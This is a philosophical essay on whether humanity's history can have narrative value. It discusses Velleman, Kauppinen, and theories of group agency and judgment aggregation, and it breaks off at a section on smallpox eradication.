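# Can humanity as a whole be the subject of a valuable narrative?

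## What it would mean for humanity to have a valuable story

Some philosophers hold that a person's life can be better or worse because of how its events connect as a story, beyond the value of each event. This added value is called narrative value. If they are right, humanity's history might have it too, although people who speak of "the human story" mostly use the phrase as a figure of speech. The subject draws on the ethics of well-being, the philosophy of history and the debate about human extinction. Jonathan Bennett wrote in that debate in 1978 that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", and Knutzen (2023) takes this remark as a starting point in *Unfinished Business*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of History and Historiography* points out that beliefs about the direction of history affect how societies face the future.

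### Two histories with the same total

Suppose that humanity lasts ten centuries, with the same number of people alive in each. Average welfare goes up by one each century from 1 to 10 in a rising history, and down by one each century from 10 to 1 in a falling history. Both total 55. We can also suppose that the same people live in both histories, each with the same welfare, but at different times. If only the sum mattered, the two histories would be equally good, and so would any other ordering of the ten numbers.

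Many people still prefer the rising history. Masny's *The Shape of History* presents the puzzle without numbers, as a choice between two worlds, Improvement and Decline, and reports a common intuition that a god deciding which one to set in motion should pick Improvement. An older counterpart about single lives is what Dorsey (2015) calls the shape of a life hypothesis, which is roughly that a life is better when well-being rises over time than when it falls. The same explanation may seem to fit both cases, especially since writers on the future often picture humanity as a single person. Toby Ord, for instance, scales a species' million-year lifespan down to an eighty-year human life, which makes humanity sixteen years old.

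Only one of the several ways to break the tie at 55 involves a story. Michael Slote proposed that goods late in a life weigh more than goods early in it. If we multiply each century's welfare by its place in the sequence, the rising history scores 385 and the declining one 220. Frances Kamm proposed that the upward pattern is itself a good, which would give the rising history a bonus for its slope. But anyone who has the ten numbers in order can calculate the weighted total and the slope without knowing anything that happened.

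A plot needs connections between events. Suppose that in the second century a league of towns builds its granaries badly and a famine follows. The survivors write down what went wrong, and in the ninth century engineers who have read the record build granaries that hold. A second history could have the same ten numbers in the same order, and so the same trend, but in it people eat well in the ninth century because the weather happens to be good. A later success draws on an earlier failure only in the first history, and a believer in narrative value can say that this makes the first history better. They could also rank a falling history with many such connections above a rising one with none.

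David Velleman's 1991 essay *Well-Being and Time*, the usual starting point, distinguishes a life that makes a better story to hear from one that is "the story of a better life", and only the second matters here. A century of sieges may make better reading than a century of building drains, but that does not make it more valuable in this sense.

Masny adapts a case from Johann Frick in which welfare follows a trend but there is no plot. Human generations live like mayflies, each laying its eggs and vanishing without trace before the next hatches. No generation does anything for, or to, any other. In one version, storms and earthquakes grow rarer over the centuries, so each generation fares better than the one before. In the other, they grow more frequent and each generation fares worse. Masny finds the two versions equally good, which is a problem for anyone who values an upward trend in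 itself. Valuing the trend also has an implication that Masny thinks is very hard to accept. Suppose ten centuries each have a welfare level of 10, for a total of 100, and the earlier ones are lowered until the sequence runs from 1 to 10. This removes 45 units of welfare and benefits nobody, yet anyone who values upward trends has to call it an improvement in one respect.

The common preference for the rising history does not on its own show that people believe in narrative value. Masny describes two histories in which nobody learns from a mistake and no effort pays off. In one, a lucky find of new resources gradually makes an unequal humanity equal. In the other, humanity starts out equal and loses that equality through neglect. The first history still seems better to Masny, who explains this by saying that it is bad to fail to conserve something valuable. If that is right, much of the preference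 for rising histories may be a dislike of loss, which does not depend on narrative.

Even for one person, it is unclear how a story adds value. The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) says the step most in need of support is the one from the claim that connections change the meaning of events in a life to the claim that they change how good the life is for the person. Humanity's case is harder because those who suffer and those who learn can be different people. In the granary case, the people who starved had been dead for seven centuries when the engineers did their work. Masny gives a real example. Later generations have learned a great deal from centuries of racial and sexual discrimination, but it would be implausible to say that their learning cancels the badness of what their ancestors suffered. The objection loses some of its force if a single thing, humanity,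 both suffered and learned, which is why it matters whether humanity can be the subject of a story.

### Topic, protagonist, author, beneficiary

"The subject of a narrative" can mean at least four things:

- the topic, which is whatever the story is about;
- the protagonist, the one whose doings and fortunes the story follows;
- the author, the one whose choices bring about the events;
- the beneficiary, the one for whom the story's value is good.

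The narrator is someone else again, who selects events and tells them as a story. We ordinarily call the person who wrote a history book its author. Here that person is the narrator, and "author" means whoever made the events happen.

An invented port city shows how far these roles can separate. A king in a distant capital has the harbour dug and gives the port a monopoly on salt. Eighty years later, his grandson takes the monopoly away. The dockside families, who had grown rich, become poor. They riot, and eventually they convert the empty salt sheds to weaving, and the city recovers. Two centuries later, a historian in another country writes a book about these events. The topic is the city. The protagonist is the community of dockside families, since the book follows their fortunes. The chief author, at least until the families take up weaving, is the royal house. The narrator is the historian,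 who never lived there. If it is good for anyone that the lean years led to recovery, it may be good for today's residents, most of whose grandparents came from elsewhere. Another historian could make the old king the protagonist of the same events, which suggests that the protagonist may be only the narrator's choice.

Humanity can be the topic of a narrative, as it is in any world history, but so can a river or an ice age. Whether it can be a protagonist is disputed, and whether it can be an author is a separate dispute. Augustine took history to be the unfolding of a divine plan, and others have attributed its course to largely autonomous technological forces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes a teleological view on which world history advances inevitably towards an end of its own, and remarks that this leaves little room for human agency. If such a view were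 true, humanity might be the protagonist of a history that it did not author. Conversely, billions of people, each pursuing their own aims, could together bring about everything that happens without the events forming the story of any single character.

The beneficiary, the one for whom the story is good, is the role most easily forgotten. People who judge the rising history better may mean that it is better for someone, or that it has impersonal value, which makes the world better without necessarily being good for anyone. Knutzen proposes an impersonal value. If welfare stayed constant while later generations found a unified theory of the physical forces, Knutzen thinks the discovery would make humanity's future more meaningful, whatever it did for anyone's well-being.

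Collective meaning of this sort is close to narrative value but distinct from it. In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, a 2025 reply to Knutzen, Masny treats collective meaning as a counterpart, for humanity, of the meaning in a single life, not as the sum of many meaningful lives. Masny then imagines science completed in fifty years by billions of people working at once, or in five thousand years by the same number spread out in time. Other things equal, the two futures have the same amount of collective meaning. Masny leaves open that a series of small steps might be worth more than one giant leap. If so, sequence would matter, and something like a plot could contribute to the value.

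### What a protagonist might have to be like

The heroes of novels usually remember things, want things and have some idea of who they are, so readers seldom ask which of these features a protagonist needs. We do have to ask this when the protagonist is humanity, and there are four candidate conditions.

Unity over time is the least demanding requirement. Whoever enjoys the ending must in some sense be the same subject who went through the beginning. The mayfly generations seem to fail even this. Ordinary generations do better because they overlap and hand things on. Knutzen compares them to a relay team in a race lasting several lifetimes, where only the last runner crosses the line but the whole team wins. A team has a looser unity than a person does, and it is an open question whether that is enough.

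Another question is how much of its past a protagonist must remember. The blog essay *An allegory for the philosophy of history* (2020) imagines a being that lives for a thousand years and can reason, plan and reflect. It knows who it is but has forgotten whole decades. Most readers would probably still say it has a life story. Humanity's records have far larger gaps, with no writing from most of the species' roughly 300,000 years.

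A protagonist may also need intentions, since without aims there is nothing for events to advance or frustrate. Science seems a promising source of such an aim because its goal is the systematic comprehension of nature. Knutzen contrasts it with art, which has no finishing line. A reviewer asked Knutzen whose goal this is, pointing out that for much of history science belonged to privileged classes in a limited range of cultures. Knutzen answers that "humanity's business" is a placeholder for all human business of the right kind, and that leaving a project incomplete can be bad even if not everyone shares the project. That answer may well be enough for an argument about extinction, but it doesn't give humanity an intention of its own.

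The most demanding candidate is self-interpretation, which means understanding one's own past, present and future as parts of one life. A dog plausibly has unity, some memory and many aims, but it probably never thinks of its life as one life. Some individual people think about the human past and future as a whole, but that doesn't settle whether humanity itself does.

### Which humanity?

How well humanity meets these conditions depends on what "humanity" refers to. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns shows that philosophers switch between several meanings of the word, often without noticing.

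"Humanity" can mean the biological species *Homo sapiens*. Its beginning and end are as clear as evolution allows, which gives it a fair claim to unity over time, but a species as such has no plans. The word can also mean everyone now alive. These people can talk to one another and might conceivably agree on something, but nearly all of them will be dead within about a century, so they can't be the protagonist of a story ten centuries long. A third meaning is all generations, past, present and future. They span enough time for a long story, but most of their members can never meet, and the early ones could not imagine the late ones. From here on, "humanity" has this third meaning unless a writer says otherwise.

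Finneron-Burns also notes that people write about humanity as if it were a corporate entity that persists while its members come and go. Some go further and tie the word to human abilities such as reasoning. If a virus took away everyone's power to reason, the species would survive, but many would say that humanity had not. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Ord would extend the term to any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to. Under these broad definitions, uploaded minds or conscious machines could continue the human story after the last human died. Finneron-Burns disagrees and thinks humanity requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. So two people can accept the same theory of narrative value and still disagree about whether a given future continues the human story.

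### The main positions

The disagreements come down to a handful of positions, some of which can be held together:

- A valuable story needs a protagonist who understands its own life, and humanity has no such understanding.
- Humanity is a group agent, meaning a group that itself has beliefs and goals and acts on them, or it could become one.
- Shared memory and storytelling can make humanity a "we" without turning it into a single agent.
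- A history can have narrative value with no protagonist at all, provided that its events connect in the right way.
- The plot of human history is the work of narrators, and the events themselves contain none.
- Narrative form adds no value of its own, even to one person's life. A book chapter that happens to share its title with Velleman's essay, *Well-Being and Time*, takes this line: narrative counts towards how well a life goes only when it affects experience. Carried over to humanity, that leaves the rising and falling histories tied at 55.

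## The view that a valuable story needs a protagonist who understands its own life

The case for requiring self-understanding comes from Velleman's 1991 essay *Well-Being and Time*. Velleman argues that the story of a life can make the life better, but that this can't be true of a cow. This matters here because humanity may be more like a cow than like a person.

### Redeeming the past

Velleman rejects the idea that a life is worth the sum of its moments. He compares two lives with equal sums. One begins in deprivation, goes through years of setbacks, and reaches success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then slides through midlife disasters into a miserable old age. Velleman expects most people to prefer the first life but doesn't insist that they are right. His argument needs only that the preference is reasonable, because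 it would be a mistake if lives were worth only their sums. People also don't keep a running total when they read biographies. After the chapters on a happy childhood, no reader thinks that fifteen good years have already limited how bad the life as a whole can be.

Timing alone doesn't explain the preference. Suppose a politician who doesn't know his own age can choose between ten years of success in his thirties and ten in his fifties. Velleman suspects he would be indifferent. He would care if he learned that the later decade would complete a slow climb and the earlier one would come just before a collapse. How his hard years ended would also matter to him. His years of campaigning would be worthwhile if they led to an election win, but superfluous if he won the lottery and retired instead, even if he were just as well off from then on.

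The best-known case compares two versions of a woman's life. In one, she divorces after ten bad years, remarries at once and is happy, but regards the ten years as wasted. In the other, she and her first husband work through their troubles, and the bad years become the foundation of a happy marriage. She is equally well off at each moment in both. Velleman thinks the second life is better because it redeems the ten years. A rival explanation is that she gets what she wanted only in the second life. To test this, Velleman supposes that throughout the ten years she also wanted, just as strongly, to start again with somebody else, but never acted on that desire. Each ending now fulfils one desire and frustrates the other, yet Velleman still prefers the one in which her efforts succeed. The life with the divorce would also be better if the first marriage taught her things that made the second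 one work, because the ten years would then not be wasted.

On Velleman's account, later events change the meaning of earlier ones, and so change how much those earlier events contribute to the value of the whole life, but they can't change how well off the person was at the time. A person therefore has two sets of interests, one in being well off at particular moments and one in having a good life. How good the life is can't be calculated from how well off the person was at each moment.

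Human history offers similar cases. Two neighbouring peoples might fight for a century and then build a federation out of their truces, or they might wall off the border and each find new partners. If welfare is the same in every case, someone who prefers the mended marriage will probably prefer the federation. But the wife lived through both the quarrels and the happiness. As in the granary case, only something larger than a person, such as the two peoples or humanity, could have both the bad century and its redemption in its history.

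### Why a cow has good moments but no good life

Velleman assumes that a cow can't think of itself as something that lasts. It can enjoy the grass now, but it has no view on whether good grass this year and bad grass next year would be better than the reverse. Velleman also holds that nothing can be good in itself for a subject that lacks even the "bare capacity" to care about it. It follows that no sequence of moments is better for the cow than any other. Its good and bad moments don't add up to anything, not even to zero, because nothing in the cow's point of view settles how to combine them. Even simple addition assumes that two equal pleasures are worth exactly twice as much as one. Velleman concludes that an early death can harm a person, who can care how their story goes, but can't harm a cow.

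The assumption may be false of some animals. A reviewer of Samuel Scheffler's *One Life to Lead* (2025) in the London Review of Books remarks that other creatures seem to live mainly in the present, but we know too little about elephants to be sure. The case of humanity depends on the principle, which does not require a protagonist to actually think about its life as a whole. A farmer who never thinks about the shape of her life still has a story that can go well or badly for her, because she could care about it under some conditions.

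However, there is a limit to the conditions we may imagine. Velleman argues that we can't show that the cow's life has value as a story by asking what a cleverer version of the cow would want for it. A cow able to compare whole lives would have turned into something else, he says, and this cleverer animal would see no point in wanting the real cow to have desires that it can't have.

The principle is about the subject for whom the history is supposed to be good, so it isn't enough that many individual people care about humanity's history. Velleman thinks that a point of view can ground this kind of value only if some creature actually occupies it. A reader can survey ten centuries of human history, but that reader is a person born in one of those centuries, not humanity. Imagining humanity fused into a single thinker doesn't give humanity the missing capacity, just as imagining a clever cow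 doesn't give it to actual cows. If this is right, humanity lacks a total as well as a story. The rising and falling histories that both came to 55 would have no total for humanity, although the people in them would still have had good or bad lives.

### What Bradley's reply gives back

Bradley, in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?* (2015), thinks the argument already fails for the cow. Suppose a cow could either be tortured constantly until it dies or live happy and free. The second future has better moments, but if sequences of moments have no value for a cow, neither future is better for it on the whole. Bradley finds this impossible to believe and rejects the principle that led to it.

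Bradley also tries to explain why the principle seemed attractive. Some wholes are good only because their parts are, and Bradley calls this kind of value reducible. The happiness of a school class is good because each child's happiness is good, even if the class can't care about anything and each child cares only about itself. A cow's lifetime well-being can also have reducible value, so a cow can have a good life. The value of a redemption story is irreducible because it comes from how the parts fit together. Bradley allows that this kind of value may require a subject that can contemplate its whole life, in which case cows would have good and bad lives but no narrative value.

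Humanity is more like the school class than the cow. By Bradley's reasoning, a history can be good for humanity in the way that happiness is good for a class, which just means that the people in it do well. This restores the total of 55 for both the rising and the falling history. Any value that set them apart, or that made the federation better than the walled border, would be irreducible, and Bradley keeps the requirement for irreducible value. So Bradley's reply to Velleman doesn't support the claim that humanity's story can be valuable as a story.

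Bradley introduces the remaining requirement with a "perhaps" and says that it is controversial whether narrative affects well-being at all. Still, there is a reason to accept the requirement. The value of a happy class depends on children who can each care about their own happiness. When a redemption takes seven centuries, nobody's concern for their own life covers all of it, so it is hard to say what makes the pattern good for humanity and not just good in general. A defender of the human story could claim only that it has impersonal value. Or they could deny that what is good for a subject must be connected to something the subject can care about, but then they would probably have to say that the plot of a cow's life affects the cow's welfare too.

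### Quests, questions and self-narratives

Other philosophers require more than a capacity to care. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre describes human life as an enacted narrative, which people live out before anyone tells it (chapter reproduced in JAGL's 2020 blog post, *Enacted Narratives, Intelligibility and Narrative Embedding*). People act with some picture of the future in mind, including goals that they are approaching or failing to approach. They are at most co-authors of what happens, since they enter circumstances that others created and play minor parts in other people's stories.

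In *Life's journeys*, Mela (2024) explains why MacIntyre thinks a whole life needs unity. Each practice, such as music or farming, has its own goods, and these can conflict. Without some view of life as a whole, a person's choice between them would be arbitrary. In *Better Life Stories Make Better Lives*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen takes MacIntyre to describe a good life as a single quest.

Humanity can co-author its story as a person can. It didn't choose its planet or its starting point, but no person chooses theirs either. MacIntyre also discusses subjects larger than a person, asking which genre the history of the Soviet Communist Party or the American presidency belongs to. But a party has a programme, and a presidency is an office that one holder passes to the next. Humanity has no such programme or office, and its members picture the future in many incompatible ways.

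However, humanity seldom has the problem that a quest is meant to solve. A person with one free afternoon has to choose between the orchard and the violin, but humanity can send some people to each. It has to choose only when everyone must share the same outcome, as with the climate. So humanity fails the condition, but this may not matter much. MacIntyre would be unlikely to support the idea of a human story in any case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, *After Virtue* recommends a shared life in small communities inspired by the Greek polis.

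Charles Taylor makes self-interpretation part of being a self. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), he holds that people are selves only insofar as they move in a "space of questions" and look for an orientation to the good. He also thinks that people want the future to redeem the past. His example, which Velleman quotes, is the narrator of Proust's novel, who realises in the Guermantes' library that the years he seemed to have wasted were preparing him to write his book.

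The example works because the man who lost the years is the man who recovers them. A historian who comes to see a forgotten famine as the first step towards better farming isn't recovering their own lost time. Also, for most of the last 300,000 years probably nobody had any idea of humanity as a whole, so nobody could ask where it ought to be going. Humanity as a whole therefore seems to fail Taylor's condition too, at least so far. But as Taylor (1994) explains in *Precis of Sources of the Self*, people's understanding of their own agency varies over history and is closely connected with how they understand their social existence, so perhaps large groups could one day come to ask such questions together.

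In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman distinguishes two meanings of the question "Who am I?" An amnesiac who asks it wants to know which person they are, while a confused adolescent wants to know what makes them the person they are. Schechtman's answer to the adolescent, as quoted in Metapsychology's *The Constitution of Selves*, is that people constitute themselves as persons by organising their experience according to an implicit narrative. A passage by Elyn Saks, which Mackenzie (2010) quotes, gives some sense of what it is like to lose this organisation. It describes moments that follow one another at random, with no core to hold them together.

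Schechtman allows the narrative to stay implicit most of the time, but the person must be able to articulate parts of it when there is reason to, for example by explaining why they did something. She also requires the narrative to fit reality, so a man alive today can't acquire a general's past by sincerely believing that he commanded the French at Waterloo.

Humanity fails the first condition because no one has the job of explaining its actions on its behalf, as a spokesperson can for a company. Archaeologists can propose reasons why humanity took up farming, but they do so as biographers would, without speaking for their subject.

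The second looks easier, since a careful world history may well be more accurate than most people's memories of their own lives. But in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, Plantikow (2008) objects that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident and so overlooks the interpretation that any intelligible story requires. Plantikow argues that, as a result, the theory wrongly denies full personhood to many people with psychiatric disabilities. The need for interpretation is hard to overlook in humanity's case, because two historians can agree on every date and death toll in the European conquest of the Americas and still disagree about its part in the human story. An accurate account would become humanity's own only if somebody's interpretation counted as humanity's.

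### Goals in place of self-narration

The weakest requirement comes from Kauppinen's *Meaningfulness and Time* (2012), which compares several invented lives. James, a night janitor, finds ten million dollars after two drug dealers shoot each other, and spends the next decade or so in Manhattan nightlife. Joan, born rich, trains as a doctor and raises the money for a clinic in Africa. Soldiers destroy it, and she ends up in a dull, badly paid night job. Momentary well-being rises over James's life and falls over Joan's, but the totals are equal. Kauppinen still thinks Joan's is the better life to have lived. In Kauppinen's view, the order of good and bad times matters little, and what counts is the goals people pursue, how they pursue them and what comes of it.

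Kauppinen calls a life coherent to the extent that earlier activities improve later ones, by leading the person to choose better goals, pursue them more ably or reach them more successfully. A visiting professor who does the same job year after year only repeats the same chapter of life. One who becomes a nurse and then a business reporter, without using anything from one job in the next, has a disconnected life. Devoting everything to a cure for breast cancer would unify a life, but it would make the whole life depend on one result and neglect friends and other goals. Kauppinen prefers a variety of goals that support one another.

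These connections are matters of fact, so a person's life can have them even if that person never tells or notices a story. Galen Strawson, who argues against narrative views and reports having no sense of his life as a narrative, could still have a fairly coherent life by this standard.

Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, turns the idea into a rough formula. The narrative value of an event for an agent is the product of three things:

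- how much the event contributes to the agent's goals, including goals the agent adopts only later;
- how valuable those goals are;
- how far the agent deserves to succeed, given what the agent has done.

The value of a whole life story is the sum of the values of its events. Kauppinen offers this as an aid to comparison and gives no exact way to set the numbers, but made-up numbers show how it works. In the granary case, we can for the moment treat the famine's survivors and the engineers who read their record as one agent. If the record contributes 0.5 towards storing food safely, the goal is worth 10, and success is deserved to degree 0.8, then writing the record is worth 0.5 × 10 × 0.8 = 4. If nobody had read the record and good weather had fed everyone instead, its contribution would have been 0, so writing it would have been worth 0.

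Events in the ninth century thus determine how valuable an act in the second century was. Velleman allows later events to change only the value of longer periods, but Kauppinen lets them change the value of the earlier moment itself. Kauppinen adopts Jeff McMahan's point that there is no deep difference between life at a moment and life over a longer period.

For Kauppinen, a story requires an agent who plans, but not one who narrates their own life. There is a story to tell once someone adopts long-range goals, makes plans to reach them and so becomes exposed to luck and obstacles. Most animals have only separate pursuits, such as finding food and then finding a mate, so Kauppinen sees no reason to think an unhappy puppyhood followed by a joyous adulthood is better for a dog than the reverse. Planning probably requires a little self-understanding, though much less than seeing your life as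 a whole, because to plan for next year you have to think of yourself as someone who will be around then.

Humanity has plenty of the factual connections. Edward Jenner introduced a smallpox vaccine in 1796, and a worldwide vaccination campaign that built on his work had wiped out the disease by 1980. An early effort contributed to a later success, the goal was clearly valuable, and the success came much more from skill than from luck. It is difficult to say whose goal it was. Jenner had goals, as did the health workers and the organisations that ran the campaign, but the formula requires the goals and the deserts to belong to one agent.

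The same difficulty affects the 4 in the granary example, which came from treating the survivors and the engineers as a single agent. Taken separately, the survivors can still gain something. Kauppinen holds that if people achieve a goal after their death, their lives were better while they were working towards it. So if the survivors wrote their record to help later generations, their own lives went better because the engineers read it, and we can explain this gain without appealing to humanity. If they wrote it only to settle who was to blame, the connection with the engineers' success adds nothing to their lives. There would be a further gain for humanity only if humanity had the goal of feeding people all along, and that would require a collective agent of some kind.

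In a footnote, Kauppinen comes closest to giving a group a story of its own. The footnote discusses a comparison, suggested by Elizabeth Harman, between two gay men. One lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance and the other through the reverse, and neither helps bring the change about. The first life still seems preferable. To explain this, Kauppinen tentatively suggests that the first change is a success for the gay community as a whole, and that when people identify with a group, their own story gains or loses value along with the group's.

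Perhaps people who identify with humanity gain in the same way when things go well for it. But this explanation assumes that the group already has a story of success or failure, so it can't show that humanity has one. Members of a threatened community also usually know that they belong to it and work together for acceptance, while few people relate to humanity in that way.

### Stories that other people hold

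Babies and people with advanced dementia can't tell their own stories, yet their families usually have no doubt that infancy and dementia are parts of a person's life. This suggests that if a story needs a teller, the teller needn't be the protagonist. Hilde Lindemann's *Holding and Letting Go* (2014) describes how families hold their members in their identities through the stories they tell about them and the way they treat them. Schechtman's *Staying Alive* (2014) similarly drops her earlier requirement that a person must narrate their own life. Infants and people with dementia live the life of a person partly because the people around them give them a place in that life.

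Someone who shares Augustine's belief in a divine plan can say that God does this for humanity. Otherwise the only candidates we know of are human beings. None of them sees the whole story, but that doesn't rule them out. Parents know a person's infancy and children know that person's old age, so between them they may hold a life that no single relative witnessed from beginning to end. Generations might do the same for humanity, each passing on what it knows. But the relatives all hold the same individual, whom they can point to and talk to. For most of history, people handed down stories about a clan, a city or a faith, and it is implausible that these people were all holding humanity without knowing it.

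In the ordinary cases, holding also fills a gap at the beginning or end of a life, and the person has their own point of view in between. The baby will one day be able to care about its life, and the person with dementia once did. Velleman's principle can probably accommodate both, but humanity has never had a period in which it could care about its own life.

The best precedent for humanity would be someone who never has the capacity to understand their own life. Lindemann discusses one, a baby sister with hydrocephaly who died very young. Her family gave her a name, a place among them and a part in their stories. If that was enough to give her an identity, then other people can hold a protagonist's whole story. The claim that the shape of her short life was good or bad for her, beyond how its moments went, goes further, and someone could accept everything Lindemann says about identity without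 accepting it.

Endings raise another problem. Camp points out in *Stories and Selves* that an event in a story gets its meaning from what it contributes to the ending. When a person dies, surviving relatives can say how that person's story ended. If humanity dies out, no human will be left to do this, and until then every human who tells humanity's story is still in the middle of it.

Holding can also go wrong, as when a family clings to a picture of someone that was never accurate, but other people who knew the person can object. The people who tell humanity's story are a small and often powerful part of it, and the dead and the unborn cannot correct them. Relatives have some standing to speak for a person because they have shared a life with that person and must answer to one another for what they say, but nobody yet has that kind of standing to speak for humanity.

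## The view that humanity is, or could become, a single agent

A bank can pursue the same goal for a hundred years although none of its staff has worked there for more than forty. If humanity were an agent in the way a bank is, feeding people could have been humanity's own goal both when the famine's survivors wrote their record and when the engineers read it seven centuries later. Humanity would then have the long-range plans that Kauppinen requires of a protagonist, and perhaps an official voice like a company's.

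### What makes a group an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit give the most influential account of such agents in their book *Group Agency* (2011). According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they set three individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions. An agent must have representational states, such as beliefs about how things are, motivational states, such as desires about how things should be, and the ability to process these states and act on them. For example, a shipping line meets all three conditions if it believes that a strait is unsafe, wants its cargo to arrive, and reroutes its ships as a result. It doesn't need a brain or feelings of its own. List and Pettit think that governments, trade unions, churches and universities can meet the conditions too. *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (Schwenkenbecher 2013) adds, from List and Pettit's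 earlier work, that a group must meet the conditions robustly, which rules out a crowd that just happens to behave sensibly for an afternoon.

Torbjörn Tännsjö suggests that we can treat any set of people as a collective agent whose beliefs and desires are a list of its members' beliefs and desires. On this view, humanity has been an agent for as long as there have been people. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, objects that a complete list of the members' attitudes doesn't settle what the group will do. That also depends on whether the group decides by majority, by unanimity or by obeying one person. We can't work out the group's decision procedure from the members' opinions about procedures either, because we would first need to know how to combine those opinions.

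### Three blocs and one decision

Suppose three blocs of states, which between them represent everyone alive, are deciding whether to act together against a global danger. They all agree that they should act if and only if the risk is high and joint action would reduce it.

| | The risk is high | Joint action would reduce it | So we should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
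| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc is consistent. B thinks the danger is real but that nothing will help, and C thinks joint action would work but that there is little to fear. Yet the majority view is that the risk is high, that joint action would reduce it, and that the blocs shouldn't act, which breaks the rule they all accept. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in courts with several judges. Pettit called it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise whenever people need a common view on connected questions.

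The conflict can be even sharper. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. We can adapt their case by adding a third premise, that the blocs can bear the cost, and having each bloc reject a different premise. Each premise then has a two-to-one majority, but all three blocs oppose acting. If they follow the majority on the premises, they will do something none of them supports.

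A better voting rule wouldn't remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can guarantee complete and consistent collective judgments if it works for any combination of consistent individual judgments, counts all voters equally, and treats all propositions alike, so that a pattern of votes that is enough to accept one proposition is enough to accept any other. This holds whenever the questions include two separate propositions, their conjunction, and the negation of that conjunction.

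The proof can be shown with three blocs, where a different pair accepts each of three statements: the risk is high, joint action would reduce it, and these two claims are not both true. A rule that treats blocs and propositions alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself by holding that each claim is true and that they aren't both true. If it rejects them, completeness requires the group to accept their opposites, so it again contradicts itself by holding that each claim is false and that both are true.

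Dietrich and List (2005) call it controversial to require that a rule treat all propositions alike, and in *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation* they prove a theorem without that requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes another of their results, which requires only that the verdict on each proposition depend on the votes about that proposition alone, and that the group accept whatever its members unanimously accept. If the propositions are connected closely enough, the only rules that meet these conditions and always give complete and consistent verdicts are dictatorships, in which one voter's judgments always become the group's.

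To stay consistent without a dictator, a group has to relax one of the other conditions. It can leave some questions unanswered. Its members may happen to disagree only along a single dimension, which prevents some of the conflicts. Or it can let its answers to some questions settle its answers to others. The blocs act if they vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, but not if they vote only on the conclusion and take no collective view of the premises.

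A further difficulty is that humanity would have to be a single agent over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. When it has to decide in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier announcements bear on the answer even if a new majority would like to ignore them. The party can keep to its earlier judgments or revise them, but it has to treat them as its own. For humanity to do the same, living people would have to treat the decisions of earlier generations as commitments to keep or revoke, but mostly they just inherit the consequences.

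Humanity would also need a procedure whose results people accept even when they lose. If the blocs decide by voting on the premises, B and C must carry out a policy that both opposed. Citizens do this routinely when they pay a tax they voted against. No body has the authority over all of humanity that a state has over its citizens, and states can often stay out of a treaty or withdraw from it. By List and Pettit's standard, humanity isn't an agent now, although their theorem doesn't rule out its becoming one.

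### Agreements, plans and points of view

Looser groups can also do things together. Margaret Gilbert's best-known example is two people taking a walk together. They are jointly committed to walking as a body, so neither may simply wander off, and each has standing to complain if the other does. Gilbert calls people with such a commitment a plural subject. In a commentary on Gilbert, Virginia Held explains that joint commitment unifies a group as an agreement unifies its parties, even if the group's members never made an agreement.

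Eight billion people could be jointly committed only if they were all ready to act together and this was common knowledge among them. Most people have never expressed such readiness to humanity at large. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, points out that nobody can choose whether to take part in human civilisation, so it can't be a plural subject if that requires an explicit agreement. Sandberg thinks that no explicit agreement is required. But even a tacit commitment needs parties who can respond to one another, and the dead and the unborn can't. One generation can urge the next to continue its work, but if the next generation never commits itself, it breaks no joint commitment by doing something else.

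On Michael Bratman's less demanding account, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it together, partly because of the other's intention, and all this is common knowledge between them. Their detailed plans must also mesh, meaning that all of them can be carried out together. If one painter cares only about the colour and the other only about the price, a cheap tin of green paint may suit both. They don't need to have the same reasons or become a new agent. Scott Shapiro extends the approach to very large groups, but Collins notes in *Abilities and Obligations* that shared agency of Bratman's kind doesn't imply a group agent.

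Humanity as a whole has never shared even this kind of intention. To do so, every able person would have to intend that humanity do something, and be willing to adjust their own plans to the others'. Across generations, only the later people can respond to what the others do. A mason who expects to die before the cathedral is finished can leave walls that will bear a roof, and later masons can fit the roof to the walls, but the first mason can't respond to their work. Masons whose working lives overlap can share an intention in the full sense. The resulting chain of shared intentions may be enough to make the cathedral a single project, but it does not follow that the first and last masons ever intended anything together.

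Carol Rovane gives the most promising account of how an agent could outlive its members. In *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, Rovane (2017) argues that an agent's point of view, even an individual person's, comes from activity that aims at rational unity and is never simply given. This activity can span several human lives, and the thoughts of different people would then be related as one person's thoughts are. If one member planned a harvest festival for June and another believed the crop would ripen in August, the group would have to fix the conflict as a person fixes a mistake in their own plans, rather than treat it as a difference of opinion.

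On this account, an agent need not begin at birth or end at death, but it must be committed to unity. A group agent must be committed to reaching a consistent set of beliefs, preferences, hopes and fears, even if it hasn't reached one yet. Collins uses this test to count humanity among the groups that clearly aren't agents, because the world's population has no such commitment. The dead also couldn't have been committed to reaching a common view with people they knew nothing about. Living people can study and even adopt a medieval farmer's beliefs, but that doesn't make them and the farmer part of one deliberation. An agent that included everyone might also be unwelcome, because people value having their own points of view. For Rovane, whether the members of a group agent remain separate agents is a further question.

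### Who eradicated smallpox?

Eradicating smallpox is perhaps the best candidate for something humanity has done. Ord (2020) cites it in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* as a project too great for any individual or country to complete alone.

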